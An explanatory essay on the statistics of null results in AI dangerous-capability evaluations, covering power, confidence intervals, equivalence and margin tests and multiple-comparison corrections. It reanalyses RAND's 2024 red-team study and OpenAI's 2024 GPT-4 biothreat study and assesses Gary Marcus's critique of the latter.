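# What null results show about dangerous AI capabilities: statistical power, equivalence tests and upper bounds

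## What a finding of no difference can and cannot show

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities before release. For example, they test whether a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon or could break into a computer network on its own. Government institutes and independent researchers run similar tests. Many of the results that these groups published between 2024 and 2026 are null results, meaning that people with the model did not do significantly better than people without it, or that the model tried a task several times and failed. Developers often cite such results in a system card, the report on capabilities, tests and safeguards that they publish with a model.

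A null result may mean that the model gives no help worth worrying about, or that it gives real help that the study was too small or too noisy to detect. Medical researchers have long faced the same problem with drug trials, and their tools apply to AI evaluations almost unchanged. Which explanation the data support depends on what the researcher presumes before seeing them and on how much help counts as negligible.

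### Uplift

Studies with human participants try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with baseline resources alone, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, lists several conflicting definitions of the term. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes in a model's own performance between versions.

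*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. When the outcome is success or failure, performance is the success rate, and the ratio is called the risk ratio. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means people did worse with it.

If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they did not have. In a small study, an infinite ratio can also occur by chance. If ten people each have a 10% chance of succeeding without the model, all ten will fail about one time in three.

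### A trial with 100 people in each group

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people, split them at random into two groups of 100, and give everyone the same task, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. One group, the baseline arm, may use the internet but not the model. The other may use both. Ten people succeed in the baseline arm and 14 succeed with the model, so the risk ratio is 1.4 and the difference is 4 percentage points.

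The standard analysis starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the researcher presumes true until the data contradict it. The claim is usually "no effect", which in this trial means "no uplift". The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this wide, in either direction, if there were no uplift. For 10 against 14 it is about 0.38. By convention only a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant, so the researcher reports no significant uplift.

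A study can accurately report that it found no significant difference, but it is a mistake to shorten this to "the model gives no uplift". Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot measure how likely that hypothesis is. A high p-value means that the data would be unsurprising if the model gave no uplift, but they might be just as unsurprising if the model were dangerous. Halsey cites an estimate that around half of scientific papers treat a non-significant result as showing no effect.

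The medical statisticians Altman and Bland made the classic case against calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference (*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, 1995). They argued that such a trial has usually shown only that evidence of a difference is lacking. Their example is a comparison of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, in which the researchers enrolled 100 patients although a calculation had called for 1,800. With so few patients, they had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about existed, the same chance as if the treatments were identical. The researchers concluded that the treatments worked equally well, although their data were compatible with cure rates 20 percentage points apart.

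That trial had too little statistical power, which is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. The 0.05 convention limits how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis (a false positive), but not how often it fails to reject a false one (a false negative). To reduce false negatives, researchers have to run a larger or less noisy study. If the model really doubled the success rate, from 10% to 20%, the invented trial would have about an even chance of a significant result. The rest of the time, the researchers would report no significant uplift despite the doubling.

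### What the data leave open

A confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. It is the range of effects that the data do not reject at a stated level. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the textbook reading: if researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, roughly 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. For a risk ratio, the usual method works on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio in the invented trial is

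√(1/14 − 1/100 + 1/10 − 1/100) ≈ 0.39

and the 95% interval runs from 1.4 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.39) to 1.4 × e^(1.96 × 0.39), or from about 0.65 to about 3.0. The model may have cut people's success by a third. It may have done nothing, or doubled success, or very nearly tripled it.

Checking the confidence interval often changes the interpretation of a published null result. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) gives the example of a trial whose published conclusion was that removing the adenoids does not prevent further ear infections, but whose 95% interval included an absolute reduction in risk of 18%.

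Some researchers instead report the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. In the invented trial, this is a rise in success from 10% to about 25%, a risk ratio of 2.5. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a paper on software tools that fail without warning while an AI system is using them, reports minimum detectable effects of 17 to 19 percentage points for four control experiments that found no difference, each with 114 pairs of runs. It concludes that these null results do not prove equivalence.

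This is a useful habit, but the minimum detectable effect is meant for planning a study and is a poor guide to interpreting a finished one. In one of those four controls, the observed difference was exactly zero and the 95% interval ran from about −5 to +5 points, far tighter than a minimum detectable effect of 17 would suggest. The minimum detectable effect can also understate the uncertainty. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, counts a non-significant finding as a "bounded absence" only for effects above the minimum detectable one. Under that rule, the invented trial would bound uplift at 2.5, although its 95% interval reaches 3.0. For formal equivalence claims, the paper uses a stricter standard that requires the whole 95% interval to lie inside a band the researchers chose before the run.

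### The opposite presumption

Choosing such a band in advance changes the null hypothesis. Before the trial, the researchers set a margin, the largest uplift they will treat as negligible. If the margin is a doubling (a risk ratio of 2), the null hypothesis is that the model gives at least that much uplift, and the researchers must reject it before they can call the uplift negligible.

If the model did double success, a trial of this size would give a ratio of 1.4 or lower roughly one time in six. That is too often to rule out a doubling, so we cannot reject the hypothesis of dangerous uplift, just as we could not reject the hypothesis of no uplift. From the same 24 successes, a researcher could correctly report either that the trial found no significant uplift or that it failed to exclude a doubling. A reader who saw only one of these statements would get a poor idea of the trial.

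The two tests give such similar results because 1.4 is almost exactly halfway between 1 and 2 on the logarithmic scale. A likelihood ratio compares the two hypotheses directly by measuring how much more probable the data are under one than under the other. Halsey reports a suggested threshold of 8 for moderately strong evidence. The invented trial gives a ratio of about 1 for "no uplift" against "a doubling", so it provides almost no evidence for one over the other.

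Statisticians usually present the reversed presumption as an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the common form, in which the researcher presumes that the effect lies beyond a margin on one side or the other and runs a one-sided test against each. For dangerous capabilities, the upper test is enough, because people don't need protection from a model that makes would-be attackers worse at their task. Lakens allows for this by setting the lower limit to negative infinity, which leaves a one-sided margin test. Drug researchers run the same kind of test in the opposite direction, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin.

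Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, note that an equivalence test at the 5% level corresponds to a 90% confidence interval. Krishnamachari's recipe uses the 95% interval, which is stricter. The invented trial fails under both, because even its 90% interval extends up to about 2.7.

A test that presumes no uplift limits false alarms to 5%, but its chance of missing a danger depends on the size of the trial. In the example, it would miss a doubling about half the time. A test that presumes at least a doubling limits the chance of missing one to 5% however small the trial is, but a small trial will then often fail harmless models. With 100 people in each group, a model that gave no help at all would pass a test on the 95% interval only a little more than a third of the time. When missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, the researcher should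 presume the danger, so that the fixed limit applies to the worse mistake. This also gives a developer who hopes for a null result a strong reason to enlarge the trial, whereas the usual test gives them little reason to do so.

Altman and Bland wrote in 1995 that it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they doubted that an absence of evidence could justify inaction where public health is at stake. Vaccaro and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harmful uplift. They ask for 95% power, lenient corrections for multiple tests, and equivalence tests to support any claim of no difference.

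By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005 before anyone claims a new causal effect of AI, arguing that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. In the invented trial, that threshold would cut the chance of detecting a doubling from about a half to about a fifth. The advice suits a claim that an AI tool makes programmers faster, where the main worry is hype. For a dangerous capability, missing a real effect is the worse mistake, and the stricter threshold makes it more common unless researchers add a margin test. The paper does suggest considering such a test when the expected effect is small or null.

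### Four verdicts

If the trial had ten times as many people and the same success rates, 100 of 1,000 would succeed with the internet and 140 of 1,000 with the model. The risk ratio would still be 1.4, but the 95% interval would shrink to about 1.10 to 1.78. That interval excludes both 1 and 2, so the model does help, but it less than doubles the success rate.

Comparing the interval with 1 and with the margin gives one of four verdicts. The table adds two more invented outcomes so that the examples cover all four.

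| Successes with the internet only | Successes with the model | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Verdict with a margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 2.4 (1.2 to 4.8) | Uplift shown |
| 100 of 1,000 | 104 of 1,000 | 1.04 (0.80 to 1.35) | Uplift shown to be below the margin |
| 100 of 1,000 | 140 of 1,000 | 1.4 (1.10 to 1.78) | Both |
| 10 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 1.4 (0.65 to 3.0) | Neither |

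A test against "no uplift" alone gives the same result, "no significant uplift", for the trial with 104 successes and the trial with 14, although the first clearly excluded a doubling and the second could not. A trial can also find an effect that is both statistically significant and too small to matter. Tomek and colleagues treat this as an ordinary outcome of large samples, where researchers can measure small effects precisely.

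For the larger trial, the p-value is about 0.006, which is significant by the usual convention but just misses the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims. The p-value does not show whether a rise from 10% to 14% is too small to matter.

### Choosing the margin

These verdicts depend heavily on the margin. With a margin of 5, the 200-person trial would count as proof that uplift is negligible, since its interval stops at 3.0. With a margin of 1.5, even the 2,000-person trial would fail to show this. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern. The invented trial would almost certainly detect an effect of that size, which would mean 50 successes instead of 10. But a fivefold threshold is generous, since a model that quadrupled the number of people able to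 carry out an attack would fall below it.

No formula gives the right margin. Tomek and colleagues say that it depends on the context and on the consequences of acting on a result. For comparison, they cite the standard from drug regulation, under which a copy of a drug counts as bioequivalent when the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two drugs lies between 0.80 and 1.25. That range concerns how the body absorbs a drug and has no direct bearing on weapons or hacking, but it suggests how tight a margin can be when regulators have settled on one.

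For dangerous tasks, the starting success rate matters as well as the relative increase. A doubling from 10% to 20% adds one success for every ten people who try, while a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% adds one for every thousand. How much either increase matters depends on how many people would try and what one success could do.

Krishnamachari insists that researchers declare the margin before they see the data and tie it to an outside criterion. Otherwise, in the example, anyone who already knew that the interval ended at 3.0 could set a margin of 3.5 and declare the model safe.

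### When trials have to be small

One practical objection is that trials of dangerous skills are expensive and few people can take part in them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, argues that studies of real uplift will most likely be too small to have much statistical power, and that researchers should therefore combine the numbers with close observation of what participants do. The observations may well be worth having, but a small sample can settle little on its own. The pilot describes its results as consistent with uplift. The results of the invented trial are also consistent with uplift, but they are equally consistent with no uplift.

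Small trials can still exclude very large effects, as the 200-person trial excludes a fivefold gain. Combining them can also reveal an effect that most of them don't detect individually. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, and doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value. Taken together, the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

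The same can happen with uplift. Suppose that ten teams each run the 200-person trial, and each finds 10 successes without the model and 14 with it. Every team reports no significant uplift, but the pooled data, 100 successes against 140, show that the model helps. Counting the ten null results as ten pieces of evidence for safety would therefore be a mistake.

But pooling requires the counts, which evaluators do not always publish. Vaccaro and colleagues compiled a table of nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks. Four entries give no uplift figure, only the remark that the result was not significant.

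## RAND's red-team study of 2024

In an early controlled study of uplift for RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack better than the internet alone did. RAND published every team's score, so anyone can recompute the null result. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the findings are out of date, but the study is still a good example of how little a small sample can rule out.

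The study was a red-team exercise, in which experts play the part of an attacker. The main comparison involved twelve teams of three researchers. RAND aimed to give each team one strategist, one member with experience in biology and one with experience of language models. Three further teams with different backgrounds joined a side investigation.

RAND wrote four scenarios, each with its own attacker, aims and resources. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a model RAND called A, and a third had the internet and a model called B. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. The teams did no laboratory work.

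Eight experts then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged whether the biology was feasible and four judged the operation. RAND multiplied the two groups' average scores and took the square root to get a viability score, so that good logistics could not make up for unworkable biology. A plan that scores 3 on both has a viability of 3, but a plan that scores 5 and 1 has only 2.2.

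| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30 on the 9-point scale, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). None of the twelve plans came close to 7, the lowest score that RAND called satisfactory. If RAND had recorded only whether each plan was satisfactory, every team would have failed and there would have been no differences between teams to compare.

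### Recovering an interval from a p-value

Mouton and colleagues reported differences and p-values but no confidence intervals. A reader can recover a rough interval from those two numbers alone. Altman and Bland gave the steps in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value* (2011), and Scientifically Sound's *How to calculate the confidence interval from a p value* (2016) works through an example. The first step turns the p-value into z, the number of standard errors between the observed difference and zero:

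z = −0.862 + √(0.743 − 2.404 × ln p)

For p = 0.64, z is about 0.47. Dividing the difference by z gives a standard error of 0.22 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 0.47. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −1.1 to +0.7 points.

We could not have learned this from the p-value alone. A difference of 0.022 points with the same p-value of 0.64 would have a confidence interval one tenth as wide, which would be strong evidence that the models had almost no effect on the average score.

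The method requires an exact p-value. Altman warns that using p = 0.05 for a result reported only as not significant makes the interval too narrow. The method also requires a reasonably large sample, at least 60 according to Scientifically Sound, and RAND had twelve teams. The multiplier of 1.96 is correct only when the variation between teams is known. Twelve teams give only a rough estimate of it, so the multiplier has to be larger.

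The published team scores allow a better calculation. The variance of the scores is 0.34 among the four internet-only teams and 0.99 among the eight teams with a model. The standard error of the difference is therefore

√(0.34/4 + 0.99/8) ≈ 0.46

and the right multiplier for samples this small is about 2.2. For model A alone, with four teams on each side, it is about 2.7. This calculation reproduces the test statistics in RAND's report, and it gives wider intervals than the shortcut does.

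| Comparison with the internet-only teams | Difference in average score | p-value | 95% interval from the p-value | 95% interval from the team scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models together | −0.22 | 0.64 | −1.1 to +0.7 | −1.2 to +0.8 |
| Model A | +0.12 | 0.87 | −1.2 to +1.5 | −1.8 to +2.0 |
| Model B | −0.56 | 0.25 | −1.5 to +0.4 | −1.6 to +0.5 |

### Why the team is the unit of analysis

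Eight experts each scored twelve plans, giving 96 scores. If those were 96 independent observations, the standard error would shrink by a factor of √8, and the interval for both models together would run from about −0.5 to +0.1. RAND could then have excluded a gain of 0.2 points.

They aren't independent, because the eight scores for one plan all depend on how good that plan is. More experts would measure the plan more precisely, but they would add no information about what a different team would have written with the same model. If ρ is the correlation between two scores for the same plan, the 96 scores carry about as much information as

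96 ÷ (1 + 7ρ)

independent ones. That is 96 if the scores of a plan have nothing in common, about 21 if ρ is 0.5, and 12 if the experts always agree. Mouton and colleagues write that the experts mostly agreed from the start. The experts also met for two days, heard the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores for each plan, and only then gave their final scores. So ρ was probably high, and RAND was right to analyse the team averages.

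Counting people instead of teams causes the same confusion. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists RAND's sample size as 45, the number of people in all fifteen teams, and describes an OpenAI study with 100 participants as more than twice as large. But OpenAI's participants worked alone, while RAND's worked in teams of three that each wrote one plan. The OpenAI study therefore had about eight times as many independent pieces of work as RAND's main comparison.

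With so few teams, one unusual team can change the result a lot. The internet-only team in scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and Mouton and colleagues suspect that it underperformed. Without scenario 4, the average difference would be −0.57 instead of −0.22. Comparing teams only within the same scenario removes the effect of scenario difficulty, but it leaves only four differences to average, and the interval is still wide, at −1.4 to +1.0.

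Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tried to reduce this noise in a larger planning study at Amazon. One group wrote a plan without a model and revised it with a model the next day. Comparing each person's two plans removes differences in skill between people. However, no group revised its plans without a model, so any improvement could come partly from the extra time. The study also compared separate groups who planned from scratch, as RAND's did.

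### How large a gain the data exclude

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their small sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 points and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, has since recommended that developers disclose what a small uplift study has the power to detect.

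Both of RAND's figures are optimistic, though. An observed difference of 1.0 would have just about reached significance. But if the true effect were 1.0, the observed difference would fall below 1.0 about half the time, so the study had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of that size. For the usual 80% power, the true effect would have to be around 1.4 points. Because the required sample grows with the square of the precision, detecting a difference of 0.22 would take closer to twenty times as many teams, and over thirty times for 80% power.

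RAND did not set a margin. If it had chosen a margin of one point in advance, the two models together would have passed a one-sided margin test (p ≈ 0.01), but with a margin of half a point they would have failed (p ≈ 0.07).

A gain of 0.8, the top of the interval for both models, would lift the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3. RAND defines a score of 4 as a plan with multiple flaws that needs additional effort. So the study is fairly good evidence that the two models, taken together, did not bring the average plan close to success.

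This conclusion is weaker for each model separately, and an attacker would not use the average of two models. Model A's interval reaches +2.0, which would put the average plan at about 5.5, a level at which RAND defines plans as having only modest or minor flaws. Model A's teams also scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only teams on operational feasibility (p = 0.14), with an interval of about −0.5 to +2.3. Mouton and colleagues suggest that this may be chance. They may well be right, since they ran several such comparisons, but twelve teams are too few to tell.

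### The "capability frontier"

The first key finding in RAND's report is that planning a biological attack lies beyond the models' "capability frontier". The phrase echoes earlier research on consultants that Mouton and colleagues cite. Consultants with a language model did more than 40% better on tasks inside the frontier, and were 19% less likely to reach the right answer on a task outside it. Those researchers could place a task inside or outside the frontier because they had measured a gain or a loss. RAND's interval includes both gains and losses, so the result does not show which side attack planning is on.

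The report gives reasons to doubt its null result. The researchers did not measure how far the models' abilities fell short of what planning an attack requires, and they note that later models might be capable enough. They also list three possible explanations for the null result: the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, the study's design may have held them back, or the task may be very hard. They acknowledge that the first two could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous.

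According to the teams, Model A refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it complained that they had to go back to ordinary search. Model B was more willing to answer, but it gave information in small pieces that its users had to check for errors. RAND did not test models without safeguards, so the study may have measured how often a model refused rather than what it knew, especially for Model A.

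Mouton and colleagues also conclude that differences between teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. The twelve teams clearly differed a lot, with scores from 1.98 to 5.11, although some of that range reflects the scenarios. But a large spread between teams makes the effect of a model hard to measure, and doesn't show that the effect is small. A gain of 0.8 would be nearly as large as the standard deviation among the teams with a model, which was about 1.0.

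Some summaries of the study therefore deserve more trust than others. The data support the statement that RAND found no statistically significant difference in the viability of plans, and the report's statement that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND's short summary states that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, which is defensible if the reader notices "measurably", although the study measured plans, not attacks. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter item about the study, states that the models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack", which a study of twelve teams could not have shown.

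Walsh (2024) raised a similar objection in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He thought RAND might have overstated its results by concluding publicly that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, because the study had tested only planning. He also noted that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. That is true, but for the two models together, the same difference in a larger study would have shown that the models made plans worse. The better reason to want a larger study is that the measured difference might have changed.

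Walsh also objected that numerical scores discard much of what the experts read. Two plans may both score 3 for different reasons, and a model might fix one kind of flaw but not the other. He suggested comparing the content of the plans to see where and why they failed. Mouton and colleagues made a similar point about their own scores and proposed dividing them into finer categories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* goes further and rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies, partly because regulators do not yet need a single yes-or-no answer.

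Unlike the scores, RAND's chat logs and interviews suggest why the models failed to help. But a team that found its model unhelpful does not know how well it would have done without the model.

### What happened to the finding afterwards

Peppin and colleagues reviewed this study and a few others at the end of 2024 and concluded that current, publicly available language models did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out an attack. "Meaningfully" implies a margin, and RAND had not set one. The models RAND tested were also more than a year old by then.

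RAND later published a paper by other authors with a much more worrying conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three models from 2024 about a difficult laboratory procedure, judged their guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users. The study had no baseline arm, so its evidence cannot show uplift.

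Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The participants worked through eight sets of biology tasks on a computer and did not write attack plans, so the result does not contradict RAND's. Given this result, though, it is risky to assume that a null result from the summer of 2023 still holds for later models.

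## OpenAI's GPT-4 study of 2024 and its correction for many tests

RAND compared only twelve teams. In the same month, January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger experiment on a similar question. People with access to GPT-4 scored higher than people without it, but after correcting for running many tests, OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. A footnote added that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant. GPT-4 is now out of date, but the footnote started an argument that applies to any null result drawn from a long list of tests.

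OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. Everyone worked alone in a supervised session of up to five hours. The experts with GPT-4 used a research-only version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version with its safeguards.

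Each participant did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and the marking scheme. Graders marked each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing whether the participant had GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants to rate each task's difficulty. Five tasks, five metrics and two cohorts give 50 possible comparisons between people with and without GPT-4.

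Mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among the experts and 0.41 points higher among the students, although OpenAI cautioned that people with a model may simply write down more of what they find. Innovation scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 did not measurably save time or make the tasks feel easier.

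OpenAI then ran a one-sided t-test for each combination of metric, task and cohort. A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the variation among people, and a one-sided test looks for a difference in only one direction, in this case an improvement. After the correction for many tests, no test was significant. A second method, which compares the ranks of the scores instead of their averages, gave the same result.

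### What the correction does

The usual 5% limit on false positives applies to a single test. If researchers run 50 independent tests of a model that has no effect, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

This chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate, and the set is called the family. The simplest way to keep the rate at 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.001.

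The stricter threshold reduces power. With 25 people in each group, the smallest difference that a one-sided t-test will detect with 80% power is approximately

(z + 0.84) × √(2/25)

standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much scores vary within a group. The value of z depends on the threshold: it is 1.64 at 5% and 3.09 at 0.1%. OpenAI did not state how many tests it corrected for, so the table shows several possibilities.

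| Tests in the family | Threshold for each test | Chance of any false positive without correction | Smallest effect detected with 80% power | Power to detect 0.7 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one overall test) | 5% | 5% | about 0.7 | about 80% |
| 5 (one metric, one cohort) | 1% | 23% | about 0.9 | about 55% |
| 10 (one metric, both cohorts) | 0.5% | 40% | about 1.0 | about 45% |
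| 50 (everything) | 0.1% | 92% | about 1.1 | about 25% |

The formula slightly understates the smallest detectable effect for groups this small, and an exact calculation gives nearly 1.2 in the last row. An effect of 1.1 standard deviations is very large, since it would mean that the average person with GPT-4 outscored about 86% of the people without it. If GPT-4 had an effect of 0.7 standard deviations on one of the tasks, a test corrected for all 50 comparisons would miss it about three times out of four. To detect an effect of that size with 80% power, OpenAI would have needed about 65 people in each group instead of 25.

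OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. It had limited the number of participants partly because of cost and partly because every participant learns something about making biological threats. Other developers would probably run similar studies, so the number of people with that knowledge would keep growing.

Some corrections lose less power than Bonferroni's. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It keeps the same family-wise error rate and never rejects fewer null hypotheses than Bonferroni's. The choice between them can change a conclusion. In an experiment in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, one candidate setting passed under Holm's method after six others had passed,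 but failed under Bonferroni's.

Holm's method would not have helped OpenAI, though, because its first step is the same as Bonferroni's. If the smallest p-value fails that step, the procedure stops.

A correction that accounted for the overlap between the tests might have helped. The same 25 people did all five tasks, and someone who writes an accurate answer probably also writes a complete one, so the 50 tests were far from independent. Bonferroni's threshold is still valid when tests overlap, but it is stricter than necessary. If all 50 tests always agreed, the family-wise error rate would be 0.1% instead of 5%.

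*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven ways of handling multiple tests in AI evaluations, including a permutation method by Westfall and Young that takes the overlap into account. To apply it to OpenAI's data, a researcher would randomly shuffle which people counted as having had GPT-4, rerun all 50 tests, and record the smallest p-value. After thousands of shuffles, the researcher would know how small that value tends to be when the model has no effect, and would set the threshold accordingly. For confidence intervals from fewer than 100 observations, the paper recommends Šidák's correction. That would have made almost no difference here, since its threshold for 50 tests is 0.1025% instead of 0.1%.

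### The footnote on total accuracy

OpenAI notes in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, it would not have needed to adjust for multiple comparisons, and the difference would have been statistically significant.

A test of the total also has an advantage that has nothing to do with the correction. When a person does five tasks, good and bad luck on individual tasks partly cancel out, so the total is a less noisy measure of that person than any single score. If GPT-4 raises every task by d standard deviations and the correlation between a person's scores on any two tasks is r, the effect on the total is

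d × √(5 / (1 + 4r))

standard deviations. Suppose that d is 0.5 and r is 0.3. The effect on the total is then about 0.75. A single uncorrected test of the total would detect it about 85% of the time, but a test of one task at the 0.1% threshold would succeed less than 10% of the time. The model and the participants are the same in both cases, so the choice of test decides whether the likely headline is "uplift" or "no significant uplift".

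Fifty corrected tests are useful for identifying the particular tasks and metrics on which GPT-4 helps, with confidence about each one, while a test of the total is useful for finding out whether GPT-4 helps people with this kind of work at all. OpenAI described its study as a "tripwire" for a model that could increase access to dangerous information, which is a question of whether GPT-4 helps at all, but its main finding of no significance came from the corrected tests.

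The footnote also allows a rough estimate of how large a gain the data leave open, assuming that it refers to the experts. (It could also refer to the students or to both cohorts.) With 25 people per group, a one-sided test is significant at 5% only if the difference is at least 1.68 standard errors. The standard error of the experts' 0.88-point gain was therefore at most about 0.52, and the 95% upper bound was at most

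0.88 + 1.68 × 0.52 ≈ 1.8 points

OpenAI summarized its results as showing that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which is a claim about an upper bound. Whether 1.8 points on a 10-point scale is mild depends on the margin, and OpenAI did not set one. It wrote that it was uncertain how meaningful the observed increases were and that the field needed research on what size of effect would matter. OpenAI published its raw data, so anyone can compute the interval exactly.

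OpenAI's discussion was more careful than its summary. It said the results may indicate that the research-only GPT-4 increases experts' ability to access information about biological threats. Later accounts left out much of this. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that GPT-4 poses "negligible additional risk". Vaccaro and colleagues' table of published evaluations lists the study with a ratio of 1.15, "not significant", and does not mention the test that would have been significant.

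### Marcus's critique

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, responded in an essay that the study should leave readers "more worried than comforted". His main objection was to the Bonferroni correction. He wrote that it exists to guard against "fishing expeditions", in which a scientist makes a huge number of comparisons without a hypothesis and reports the one that looks interesting. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis in advance, that a language model makes people more accurate. Marcus thought the company had probably made an honest mistake that understated the risk.

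He was largely right on the main question, because the study was meant to find out whether GPT-4 helps, and a single test of that would have needed no correction. Walsh called this the core objection to the study and wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction. That claim is slightly broader than the footnote, which covers only total accuracy.

But total accuracy is easier to recognize as the obvious test once we know that it came out significant. OpenAI measured five outcomes in two cohorts and did not name one of them as primary. Testing the total for each outcome in each cohort would have meant ten tests, and a researcher free to pick the best of them afterwards would have a higher chance of a false positive. Naming the overall test before collecting the data avoids both problems. Marcus himself asked for a larger group of experts and a single preregistered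 test, which researchers publicly commit to in advance.

His other statistical arguments are weaker. He pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy with GPT-4 than without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, he argued, this would be as unlikely as getting five tails in five coin flips, which has a probability of 1 in 32 and would be significant at the 5% level.

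Unlike coin flips, these five results are correlated, because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the random assignment put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to come out ahead on every task. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between a person's scores on different tasks is 0.5, the chance that the GPT-4 group leads on all five tasks by luck is one in six.

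Marcus also quoted a colleague who expected a "massively significant" overall effect because nine of the ten comparisons went in the same direction. Ten fair coin tosses give nine or more heads about one time in 93. But if the comparisons within each cohort had a correlation of 0.5, a result like this would occur by chance about one time in 12. The real correlation may be higher or lower, and could be calculated from OpenAI's raw data. Counting directions is also worse than testing the total, because it ignores how large each difference was.

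His most striking figure was that experts were four times more likely to succeed on the formulation task with GPT-4 than with the internet alone. Four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the 8-point threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it. The standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is

√(1/4 − 1/25 + 1/1 − 1/25) ≈ 1.08

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 33. GPT-4 may have halved the number of high scorers or multiplied it by 30. Marcus also picked out this task after seeing the results for all of them, which is the practice that corrections exist to control. He was right that the result deserved a follow-up. If the true rates were 4% and 16%, a one-sided test would need roughly 75 experts in each group to have 80% power.

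He was right that a study cannot prove a null hypothesis by failing to reject it, and that 25 people per group is a small sample. His complaint that OpenAI reported neither its test nor a p-value is harder to support, because the study's appendix names every test and includes a table of p-values for the high-score totals.
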